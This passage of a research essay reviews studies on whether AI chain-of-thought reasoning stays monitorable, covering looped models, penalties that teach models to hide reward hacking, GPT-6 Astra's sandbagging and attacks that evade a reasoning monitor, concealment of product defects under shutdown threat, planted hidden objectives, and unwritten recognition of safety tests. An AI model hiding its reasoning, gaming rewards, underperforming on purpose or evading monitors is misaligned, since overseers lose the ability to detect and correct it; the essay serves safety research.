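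Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Korbak. According to Understanding AI, they wrote in an open letter that companies relying on monitorability should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further. The three believe OpenAI dismissed them for their work on this issue. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

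### Tests on models with adjustable loops

If loops make written reasoning less informative, a trained model's written reasoning should become less informative when the model runs more loops. Wang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, using four, six and eight loops. Ouro was the only open model family they knew of that could both reason well and run with a different number of loops after training. They had also tried Huginn, but it had not been trained as a reasoning model and rarely made meaningful use of the information they planted in its prompts.

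The test used eight sets of questions. In five, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a condition the model was supposed to take into account. A second language model then read the chain of thought and judged whether it showed that the model had relied on the answer or condition.

The monitorability score allows for correct answers that the model would have given anyway, using the same minimum as for the planted hints, (q − p)/q. Here p and q are the chances of a correct answer without and with the cue. The score divides the share of correct answers that the monitor flagged by this minimum:

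$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{\text{share flagged}}{(q-p)/q},\ 1\right)$$

If the minimum is 60% and the monitor flags 45%, the score is 0.75.

The clearest declines came in stress tests, which put the models under pressure to hide the cue. These are the scores of Ouro-1.4B in one of them:

| Questions | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
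| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five sets did not clearly fall. Wang and colleagues could not explain the difference by question difficulty. The samples were also fairly small. The logic set had only 50 questions, and the comparison used only those on which the cue helped at all three loop counts.

The extra loops did little to shorten the chains of thought or make the answers more accurate. One or the other would be expected if the loops had taken over steps that the model previously wrote down. In the stress test shown above, Ouro-1.4B's average accuracy across all eight sets went from 66.7% to 67.2%, and its average response grew from 3,745 to 4,177 tokens. On the logic questions, where monitorability fell most, the responses became slightly longer and less accurate. Across both models, all eight sets and both stress tests, changes in monitorability did not correlate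 significantly with changes in accuracy or length.

The way the models referred to the cue changed with the number of loops. One logic puzzle involved matching five chapter titles with five students. With four loops, the model treated the user's guess as the target, and its chain of thought contained 22 marked references to it. With six loops, it used the guess to check its own reasoning and referred to it six times. With eight, it reached the same answer without mentioning the guess.

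Of the four parts of a search, the guess first served as the objective, then became part of an evaluation, and then disappeared from the text, while the model still wrote at length. This fits the earlier argument that an objective needs less serial depth than a long series of steps and can disappear from the text before the steps do. But Wang and colleagues chose the example as an illustration, and the eight-loop model may have solved the puzzle without the guess. Eight loops is also twice Ouro's default, and this unusual setting may have changed the model's behavior.

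Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size, layer count or effective depth. Under the same kind of stress test, the looped model averaged 78.8%, while the ordinary ones ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. Without a stress test, it averaged 81.4% and the others ranged from 67.2% to 76.9%. The models also differed in training data and ability, so this is weak evidence that looping is harmless. It does count against the idea that any looped model must be much harder to monitor.

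A September 18, 2026 post by Nick Kuhn, evhu and Alek Westover concluded, more worryingly, that deep recurrent models are less robustly monitorable than normal ones, though its title limits the claim to "a setting". Wang and colleagues list it among the first studies of looped architectures through post-training, the training that follows the imitation stage. The two results can both be true, because a finished model may keep writing as before when someone adds loops, while a model trained with many loops has a chance to learn what it no longer needs to write.

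Outcome-based reinforcement learning could provide that chance, as it may have done when Qwen stopped writing out its evaluations. A model with more loops could judge harder states without writing out the evaluation, so training could remove more of its written evaluations without lowering the reward. The Ouro experiment can't reveal this effect because it changed the number of loops only after training.

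### How many loops would replace a written search

The number of loops that could replace a written search depends on how its steps rely on one another. A model might solve the four-number Countdown puzzle without loops if it were wide enough to try every sequence in parallel and had learned how to do so.

At the other extreme, every token in a chain of thought depends on the one before, and every forward pass uses the full depth of the network. Replacing 10,000 such tokens would take about 10,000 loops through the whole stack. Few real chains of thought are like this, because many tokens just complete a phrase or repeat a number. If only one token in 50 completed a step that needed a full pass, 200 loops would provide enough depth.

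One reading of measured time horizons gives a far smaller number. Recent models have time horizons seven or eight doublings longer with written reasoning than without it. If each doubling takes 1.3 times as many layers, a model would need 1.3⁷ to 1.3⁸, or about 6 to 8, times the depth to close the gap. Six to eight loops would then be enough for a model to do without written reasoning what today's models do with it.

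That estimate assumes that a repeated layer is as useful as a new one, and the answer changes enormously without this assumption. The same study found that a doubling takes 4.2 times as many parameters, so closing a gap of eight doublings would take 4.2⁸, or nearly 100,000, times as many. If doubling the number of loops were worth only a 1.5-fold increase in parameters, a model would need more than 300 million loops to close the gap, which would be an absurd design. Both calculations start from the same measurements, so those aren't enough to determine how dangerous eight loops would be.

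Loops also don't provide the growing memory that text does. A written search leaves a record of failed candidates, and each new token adds another set of activations that later steps can use. A loop only updates the activations at existing positions. A model that searched thousands of branches in loops would have to keep track of them in this fixed space or risk repeating failed ones. Short evaluations and small searches could therefore move from text into loops well before long searches with many failed branches do.

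To measure the number for a model like Astra, researchers would train versions that differ only in their loops, test each without written reasoning, and look for the point where it matches a version with fewer loops that can reason in writing. Training even one more model at that scale would be very expensive. Outsiders can't run a cheaper test on Astra itself because they can't change its loops or use its no-reasoning mode. The open looped models that Wang and colleagues tested have at most 3.5 billion parameters, and most other open looped models are base models that reason poorly even in writing. OpenAI, however, could test smaller versions of its own architecture with different numbers of loops and publish the no-CoT horizon of each.

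## How training pressure changes what gets written down

Search can also disappear from a model's written reasoning without any change to its architecture. Qwen stopped writing out its evaluations during reinforcement learning, although nobody penalized them. Developers often apply more direct pressure by penalizing extra tokens and reasoning that looks bad, rewarding answers that look good, and training on text that other models wrote.

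Suppose a model solving the 62 puzzle has learned that the grading program checks only the value of the final expression. It writes, "The checker won't notice that I use the 8 twice, so 8 × 8 − 2 will pass." The developer starts penalizing sentences like this. The model might stop cheating. It might keep submitting 8 × 8 − 2 but leave out the sentence, so that the decision to cheat moves into the activations. Or it might call 8 × 8 − 2 "a neat solution" and submit it anyway. In all three cases the penalty falls to zero, so the developer can't tell from the training record alone whether the pressure removed the unwanted search, shortened its written part or changed only its wording.

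### Penalties on bad-looking reasoning

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of such a penalty in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They studied reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. A second language model monitored a coding model's chain of thought, and the coding model lost reward when the monitor found it reasoning about a hack. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the model kept hacking but stopped mentioning it in its chain of thought.

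Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, a flagged chain of thought loses 1 point, and an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time. Honest work then earns 0.3 points on average, an openly planned hack earns 0, and a hack that the text doesn't mention earns 1. The penalty makes honest work score higher than open hacking, but silent hacking scores highest. If honest attempts always succeeded, they would earn as much as silent hacks, so a penalty on the text is most likely to backfire on problems the model can't yet solve.

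Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, deliberately created a similar case. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on short programming problems to pass the tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. In one version of the model, 86.3% of the solutions were hacks. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the hacks, compared with 2.9% of the solutions that weren't hacks. They selected this version for further study because it hid its hacks, so the figures show how bad the problem can get but not how often it arises.

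In this case the model still selected the hack, and only the written evidence was gone. The serial-depth argument implies that a long search for a new kind of hack would be harder to hide.

### Rewards that reach the reasoning through the answer

Training can change a model's written reasoning even when developers try to avoid penalizing it by showing the grader only the final answer. The same parameters produce both, so a model that learns to make its answers look harmless may start to write harmless-looking reasoning too. In the policy-gradient update, the answer's score also multiplies the terms for the reasoning tokens. If openly stating a bad plan often leads to an answer that the grader rejects, training makes both the statement and the answer less likely. OpenAI lists this among the indirect pressures that could reduce monitorability, since a model may find high-reward answers more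 easily if it avoids certain lines of reasoning.

Drori and colleagues (2025) found that supervising outputs alone can obfuscate the chain of thought. According to Anwar and colleagues' summary, Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that obfuscation learned this way can carry over to tasks not used in training. These findings qualify Pachocki's argument that outcome-only training gives a model no reason to hide bad aims. The argument works when the grader checks only whether the answer is correct, but it is weaker when the grader also judges whether the answer looks acceptable, because a bad aim that shows up in the answer can then lower the score.

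Even a grader that takes no interest in appearances can leave the objective out of the text. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on rewards that contradicted the instructions in the prompt:

| Task in the prompt | What training rewarded | Rate of hacking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% |
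| Score two equally good responses | Favouring Gemini's over Claude's | 93–100% |
| Write code that passes all tests | Passing some tests but not all | 59–67% |

Control models trained on the correct rewards never hacked on the first two tasks and did so at most 15% of the time on the third. The monitor, which read the prompt and the chain of thought, flagged only 18% of the hacking responses on average. On the first task, some answers were three times the length limit, though the reasoning before them was mostly about staying within it.

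This comes closer to testing for unstated objectives than the experiments with planted hints did, because the criterion came from training and appeared nowhere in the prompt. The visible reasoning described a search for an answer to the stated task, but the model followed a different criterion when it wrote the answer. However, writing too much and preferring one label are simple behaviours that a model could learn as habits, without representing any objective or comparing candidates against it. The monitor also missed the violation only because it couldn't see the answer, and anyone who counted the answer's words would have noticed it.

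### Documents about monitoring

A model can learn to hide its reasoning without being rewarded for it. Anwar and colleagues repeated an experiment by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026) in which OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was trained by imitation on synthetic documents. The first documents taught the model to conceal product defects when acting as a customer-support agent. Later documents described a monitor that reads chains of thought and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor detected concealment. None of the documents contained an example of obfuscated reasoning.

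Before this training, the model denied a defect in 0.7% of the conversations where one existed. Afterwards it denied the defect in 55.6%, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials. The model had apparently connected a description of an incentive with its own behaviour. Since ordinary web text also describes monitors and what they look for, hiding the reasoning from all graders would not rule out this effect.

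The first set of documents gave the model a new aim, and the second changed how it wrote about that aim. Pachocki and colleagues found that model-generated data can raise CoT controllability, which suggests that training text can also affect how a model writes about its aims in less contrived settings.

### Charging for length

Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers often reward models for keeping it short. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty for 200 steps and had another model rate each chain of thought on two scales from 0 to 4. One scale measured whether the text included all the reasoning needed to reach the answer, and the other measured whether a person could understand it. Their monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings.

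| Questions | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| Competition mathematics | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| Many academic subjects | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

On the science questions, the score fell by 8% while the average chain of thought shrank from 71 sentences to 24. Passages that clearly changed the probability of the model's final answer made up 29.0% of the text before the training and 26.4% after it, so the model cut them about as readily as the rest. This doesn't support the idea that the training mostly removed padding.

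A length penalty applies to all written reasoning, whatever its content. It shortens the written part of a search by removing steps the model doesn't need to write, either because they are unnecessary or because the model can do them in its activations. A model with a longer no-CoT horizon can therefore drop more steps.

### Predicting when training breaks the text

Studies of training against monitors have had mixed results, and some models kept their reasoning readable under pressure. In 2026 researchers proposed a framework to predict when reasoning stays readable. It separates the output reward, which depends only on the final answer, from the CoT reward, which depends only on the written reasoning. The prediction is based on whether one honest text could earn both rewards.

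| Relation between the rewards | Example from the 62 puzzle | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict | The grader accepts 8 × 8 − 2, but training penalizes any mention of using a number twice | The text stops describing the computation |
| Orthogonal | Training rewards reasoning in capital letters | No effect |
| Aligned | Training rewards correct arithmetic in each written step | The text stays informative or improves |

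The researchers tested the framework on a task about planting backdoors in code and another about tracking a coin through a series of flips. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they didn't. In the coin task, a length penalty that conflicted with the output reward led to abbreviations that readers could no longer decode with certainty. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimize, so there may have been no obfuscation in some earlier experiments because the pressure was too weak or too brief.

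To use the framework, a developer has to know what reasoning the output reward requires. This is easy in an experiment with a planted flaw but hard when the flaw is unknown. The framework also mainly concerns tasks that the model can't do without written reasoning. Yan and Hewitt's models received no CoT reward, so there was no conflict to predict, but the behaviours were simple enough for the models to perform without writing out their reasoning.

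Training on outcomes can even make reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. They measured monitorability mainly with planted hints. Their score multiplies the share of hint-driven answers that a monitor flagged by the share of other answers it didn't flag. For example, shares of 80% and 90% give a score of 0.72.

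| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures are probably somewhat too high because they use the best result in the first 300 steps, which favors lucky fluctuations. The differences between kinds of data are more informative. Instruction-following problems, which ask for answers that meet explicit constraints, improved monitorability most at first, and also helped when the researchers added them after other training. Science problems made one of the two models considerably less monitorable on programming questions. Monitorability did not reliably improve with performance.

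Xiong and colleagues traced the gains mainly to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt. They found no sign that the answers depended more on the written reasoning. This helps reconcile their result with Yan and Hewitt's. A model that attends more to its prompt will mention a planted hint more often, but that attention doesn't help it report an objective that exists only in the reward. The training may therefore have made the models better at reporting influences visible in the prompt without making them write out more of their search.

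OpenAI saw a similar pattern in two of its own large reinforcement learning runs, where monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. It warned that two runs are limited evidence and that much larger runs might behave differently.

### CoT controllability from GPT-5.5 to Astra

A model under pressure to change its chain of thought can do so only if it has some control over what it writes in it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported how much control 13 reasoning models had. The tests paired problems from existing benchmarks with instructions about the chain of thought, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain words. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

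Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one open model, controllability fell more than tenfold during training. This suggested that ordinary reinforcement learning would keep the problem small.

GPT-6 Astra broke the pattern six months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares chains of thought of similar length, because short ones are easier to control and Astra tends to write less. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a separate test whose figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

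| Model | OpenAI, 750–1,250 tokens | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 93% |

Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, the reverse of what OpenAI had seen before. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and is still investigating the cause. It found that controllability rose together with what models can do without written reasoning.

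A model can most freely choose the words that its answer doesn't depend on. When Astra was told not to reason about a trivia question and to think about anything else, it described a quiet room with a sunlit desk and then gave the right answer. It could do this because it didn't need the text to recall a name. A longer no-CoT horizon should therefore give a model more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, even without training in that control.

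Controllability is only a proxy for the danger that a model will hide its reasoning for its own purposes, because the tests measure whether the model obeys a user's instructions. Many of those instructions concern style, and a chain of thought written entirely in lowercase can still reveal a bad plan. Low controllability also doesn't guarantee an informative chain of thought, because training can make reasoning less informative without the model choosing what to hide, as with Yan and Hewitt's models.

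More direct tests show that Astra can use its control. OpenAI told it to deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its chain of thought caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only mentioning the monitor made no difference in that test. But when OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target, mentioning a monitor made it write much less reasoning, and the monitor caught fewer of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught them all.

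In OpenAI's tests without any pressure to hide, much of Astra's lower monitorability came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty. The gap with GPT-5.6 Sol largely closed on several kinds of task when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length. It remained on health questions where a patient's opinion had shifted the answer, because Astra gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion. On impossible coding tasks, Astra's short chains of thought tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code organization, while GPT-5.6 Sol's described it more plainly as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't think the milder wording was necessarily deliberate.

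### The cost of readable reasoning

Developers could choose models that have to write more. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that performed equally well. A small model that reasoned at length could match a large one and was easier to monitor.

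A model with a quarter of the parameters needs roughly a quarter of the computation per token. If it has to write eight times as many tokens to match the larger model, each answer takes about twice as much computation. A developer could instead use that extra computation to let the larger model think longer, which would give slightly better results but less monitorability. OpenAI calls what the developer gives up by choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax".

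The size of the tax is uncertain. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the small models might fall further behind on unfamiliar problems. The comparison also left out users' waiting time, which grows with every written token.

A smaller model has less capacity in each forward pass, so a learned optimizer has to do more of its search through the text rather than in activations, even when training neither penalizes nor rewards the wording. The objective can still be absent from the text.

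OpenAI also tested a measure that uses less compute, asking the model follow-up questions after it has answered and monitoring the reasoning it writes in response. This generally improved monitorability, mostly for models that had reasoned briefly. The models revealed more in their new reasoning than in their replies to the questions. A developer needs to do this only when an answer looks suspicious.

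### Countermeasures in training

The simplest countermeasure is to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought. OpenAI has committed to putting no direct optimization pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models. This removes the incentive that Baker and colleagues studied, but it doesn't stop effects that reach the reasoning through the answer. Developers could reduce those effects by applying penalties for bad-looking answers only to the answer's tokens. The effects could then reach the reasoning only through the parameters it shares with the answer. Astra's controllability rose even though OpenAI believes it kept its commitment.

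Another approach is to reward reasoning for being informative. For each question, Anwar and colleagues have the model write n chains of thought z, each followed by an output o. They then calculate how likely each output is after its own chain of thought and after all the others:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i|x,z_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i|x,z_k)\right)\right]$$

Here |o| is the length of the output. Suppose n is 4, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average probability is 0.275, and the difference between the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.275 is 1.07. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because a monitor would learn nothing from the reasoning about what the model was going to do.

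A model could raise this reward by inventing a code that predicts its outputs but means nothing to a reader. To discourage the model from giving words new meanings, the method limits how far its output after a given chain of thought can differ from what the original model would have produced after the same chain of thought. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model can't learn to fool a particular one.

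The researchers applied it to the Qwen model that hid its hacks:

| Version | Hacks | Correct solutions | Hacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Informativeness reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward and limit together | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the full method, the share of responses containing an undetected hack fell from about 85% to about 17%. Most of the improvement came from the model hacking less, because it wrote more of the kind of reasoning that had already led it to correct code. The remaining hacks also became easier to spot. In the customer-support experiment, denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those that remained. After the length penalty, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on science questions and kept 80.2% of the reduction in tokens.

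The researchers created each of these failures themselves, and they note that the method might not work on failures that arise naturally in stronger models. They also haven't shown that the gains persist after further training. On three safety benchmarks where they hadn't damaged the model first, the monitors' balanced accuracy rose by 3 to 11 percentage points.

The reward also measures how well the text predicts the output, which is different from explaining the output. A chain of thought that ends "so I'll answer 8 × 9 − 5 × 2" predicts the model's output almost perfectly. If the model chose that solution because of a hidden preference for ending in a subtraction, the text could get nearly the full reward without mentioning the preference.

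*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a reward for disclosing the reasons behind an answer, used when researchers have put a known influence into the prompt. The model gets 4 points if its answer follows the influence and its reasoning names it as a reason, and loses 2 if it follows the influence without saying so. It gets 0 if its answer ignores the influence and its reasoning doesn't claim otherwise. A model that follows the influence scores 6 points more by disclosing it, but it also scores higher by following the influence openly than by ignoring it. The method works only for influences that researchers can name in advance.

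Yan and Hewitt tried to do this without knowing beforehand what the reward favoured. They collected responses with a wide range of scores from different stages of training and had a language model guess what the reward favoured. They then trained the model with the best guess added to its prompt. Monitorability improved by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. A model that had favoured Gemini without saying so now wrote that it preferred the response labelled as Gemini's, regardless of content.

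Of these methods, this one comes closest to putting an objective into words. But the description is based on behaviour and scores during training, so it describes what the reward favours. For the maze agent trained where every door was red, the description would be "reach the door" whether the agent had learned to seek doors or anything red.

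## Whether an optimizer in activations can still be read

Researchers would have to examine the maze agent's activations to find out whether it had learned to seek doors or anything red. Activations are more readable than the word "opaque" suggests. If someone finds a reliable way to read continuous thoughts, for instance, a model's opaque serial depth falls even though the model hasn't changed.

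A reading can still mislead. It may describe something the activations don't contain, or something they do contain but the model never uses.

### Tools for reading a vector

A linear probe is a simple classifier. It takes an activation vector h and returns the probability that some property holds, such as "this answer is correct":

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Researchers collect activations with and without the property and adjust the probe's parameters, w and b, until it separates the two groups. The trained probe detects only that property.

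The logit lens, which turns a vector from the middle of a forward pass into token probabilities, needs no labelled examples. It can show only what can be named with a single token, and it works poorly in early layers.

Causal interventions, like those on the chess network, change the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. If it does, the model probably uses the information encoded in those activations. Probes and lenses can't establish this on their own.

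Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, added a tool that returns whole paragraphs. A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The first, V, takes one activation vector and writes a description z. The second, R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimizes the average squared error:

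$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

A vague description makes the vector hard to rebuild, so training favours informative descriptions. The finished autoencoders captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both networks on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved.

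The second network also lets researchers steer the model by editing a description. They use the network to rebuild one vector from the original description and one from the edited description, then add the difference to the model's activations. For the couplet about the carrot, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and edited related words to match. Claude Opus 4.6 then changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

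### Arithmetic in continuous thoughts

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) first tests whether models need their continuous thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models with Coconut and CODI, which both feed vectors back in place of words, and cut the reasoning short after zero to five of its six thoughts. On two kinds of category puzzle, the models almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts as with all six, much as in the experiments by Aswal, Rizvi-Martel and their colleagues. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer either directly or after thinking in vectors. With identical training, the thoughts gave Coconut no advantage on the puzzles, and CODI's two modes were within 0.4 percentage points of each other.

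The models did need some of their thoughts for arithmetic. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to each thought and kept the ten most probable tokens. In one Coconut model, 3 and 10 appeared before 30, then 5 and 8 before 40, and then 70, matching the order of the expected solution.

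A program then searched the whole test set for such sequences, working backwards from the answer. If the starting numbers didn't appear in the thoughts, it could take them from the question.

| What the program looked for | How often it found it |
|---|---|
| The expected steps, when the model answered correctly | 65–93% |
| The expected steps, when the model answered wrongly | 24–36% |
| Any of five solutions to unrelated problems | 2–8% |

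The last row shows that ten tokens per thought rarely contain a full solution by chance. But when the program had to find the starting numbers in the thoughts too, its success rate on correct answers fell to 8–17% for three of the four models. The thoughts also rarely contained operators, so the lens mainly reveals intermediate results. In the 62 puzzle, a 10 could come from 5 × 2 or 8 + 2, so a reader who saw only the 10 wouldn't know which numbers remained.

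Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method works without a known solution. The program proposes a calculation that could have produced each decoded result, changes a number in the question, and checks whether the result changes accordingly. For example, if the number of crosswords Carmen solves is changed to 4, the 30 should become 40. For the Coconut model based on GPT-2, the program found a solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, which a supervisor would most want to understand. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the model uses the decoded steps, because they changed the question, not the thoughts.

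Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, did change the thoughts, in a study that included models with up to 8 billion parameters. They found that a simple linear map could bring the thoughts much closer to the activations behind written reasoning steps. Then they intervened:

| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Removing all continuous thoughts | 10.7% |
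| Removing all but the first | 8.7% |
| Nudging an early thought toward the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Swapping in the thoughts from another problem | 2.5% |
| Swapping in the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts faithfully encode the reasoning and that the early ones are critical. Their results support a weaker claim. Removing every thought left almost nine in ten answers intact, and swapping in another problem's thoughts had far less effect than swapping in another problem's written reasoning. Researchers could steer the model by nudging a thought, but this doesn't show that the model was relying on that thought.

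### Readable snapshots and hidden procedures

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* distinguishes understanding snapshots of a model's state from using them to reconstruct how it reached its output. The snapshots were fairly readable. The model coped with only eight tokens per position, and it worked as well as before when researchers kept only the tokens with a probability above 3%.

The researchers ran the model on 800 user prompts. Most of the tokens above 3% matched or resembled the final word at that position, or matched a nearby final word. The model seemed to be passing along guesses about its wording rather than candidates in a hidden search. When the researchers always kept eight tokens, many made no sense, because the model often gave one token nearly all the probability and the other seven were arbitrary.

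Reconstructing the procedure is harder because any word in the block can change in any round, and later words can influence earlier ones. In a Countdown solution, the model could settle on "That is 62" before settling on the calculation above it, and the finished text would still look like an ordinary derivation. The researchers found initial evidence of such out-of-order reasoning in case studies. In monitoring tests adapted from OpenAI's, DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as the corresponding Gemma model.

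### Monitors and their controls

A supervisor may need only a warning that a model has relied on something it shouldn't. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared such warnings in four versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. One answered directly, one reasoned in words, and two (CODI and SIM-CoT) used continuous thoughts. The prompt presented the correct answer as the user's guess, and a monitor had to detect whether the guess had changed the model's answer.

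At first, the guess lowered CODI's arithmetic accuracy from 55.5% to 30.7%, so the researchers trained all the models to use such hints. After this training, CODI scored 54.4% without the guess and 94.5% with it, and the model with written reasoning scored 59.5% without it and 98.6% with it.

A probe on the activations at the answer gave the most consistent results, whether the model reasoned in words or in continuous thoughts. Monitors that read written reasoning could match it on arithmetic, where the steps might lead to 50 but the model answered 60. They had less evidence on commonsense questions, where several lines of reasoning can support the same answer. A monitor trained on text decoded from the continuous thoughts matched the probe on arithmetic but not on commonsense questions. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the access to a model's internals matter more than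 whether the model reasons in words.

However, the probe may have scored well by detecting difficult questions rather than any use of the guess. The guess was always correct and the trained models almost always adopted it, so it changed the answer mainly on questions the models would otherwise have got wrong.

In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima found a case where probing a looped model's activations revealed nothing that an observer couldn't learn from the prompt. Fatima used GRPO to train a model with 2.3 million parameters on a task with a reward leak in the prompt. Probes at every loop got a perfect score of 1.0. But probes on the same model before reinforcement learning also scored 1.0, and so did probes on the input vectors, before any layer had run. A single bit that recorded whether the prompt contained the leak scored 0.99.

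Fatima recommends that every study probing a recurrent model at different depths include a control on the input. Jenner and colleagues used a comparable safeguard in their chess experiment by also trying their classifier on an untrained network.

### From known steps to an unknown objective

Dilgren and Wiegreffe knew what to look for because Carmen's problem has only a few sensible solutions, each of which predicts certain numbers in a certain order. Unrelated solutions provide a baseline. Someone looking for an unknown objective has no such list of candidates. The objective might not be expressible as a single token, and there is no particular step at which it should appear.

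Probes also have to be trained on examples that differ in the property being probed, and a model's objective can be the same in every example. If every door in a maze is red, a probe for "the agent is heading for a door" would work equally well on an agent that was heading for something red. Researchers would need mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors to tell the two goals apart, so they would already have to suspect that colour mattered.

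Natural language autoencoders can be used without first suspecting anything specific. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried theirs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted objective. The model's training included documents about a fictional study of 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. To succeed, an AI agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such biases; noticing the chocolate wasn't enough. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, agents with the autoencoder succeeded in 12% of runs without seeing the training data. Agents limited to conversation or an older interpretability tool essentially never did.

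The result depended on the layer. An autoencoder trained just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models. Those trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not what connected them, so someone reading only the later layer would have missed the objective.

Finding an objective that nobody had planted would be harder. Here, the training documents described the biases in words, and the autoencoder started as a copy of the model trained on those documents. An objective that emerged from outcome rewards might have no such description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that models may be unable to verbalize some of the information in their activations, such as the trigger of an implanted backdoor.

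Another of their experiments came closer to changing an objective. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for a random odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the autoencoder's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the resulting vector at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, which suggests the edit changed its criterion for choosing. The evidence is limited because the criterion came from the prompt, small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and the effect apparently didn't replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

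### Unwritten recognition of tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized safety tests without writing that it did. They took activations at 50 random tokens of each response and had the autoencoder describe them. A response counted as aware if a grading model found recognition of a test in any of the 50 descriptions. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

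In one scenario, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who planned to retire it was having an affair. It declined to blackmail him, and its response never mentioned a test, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

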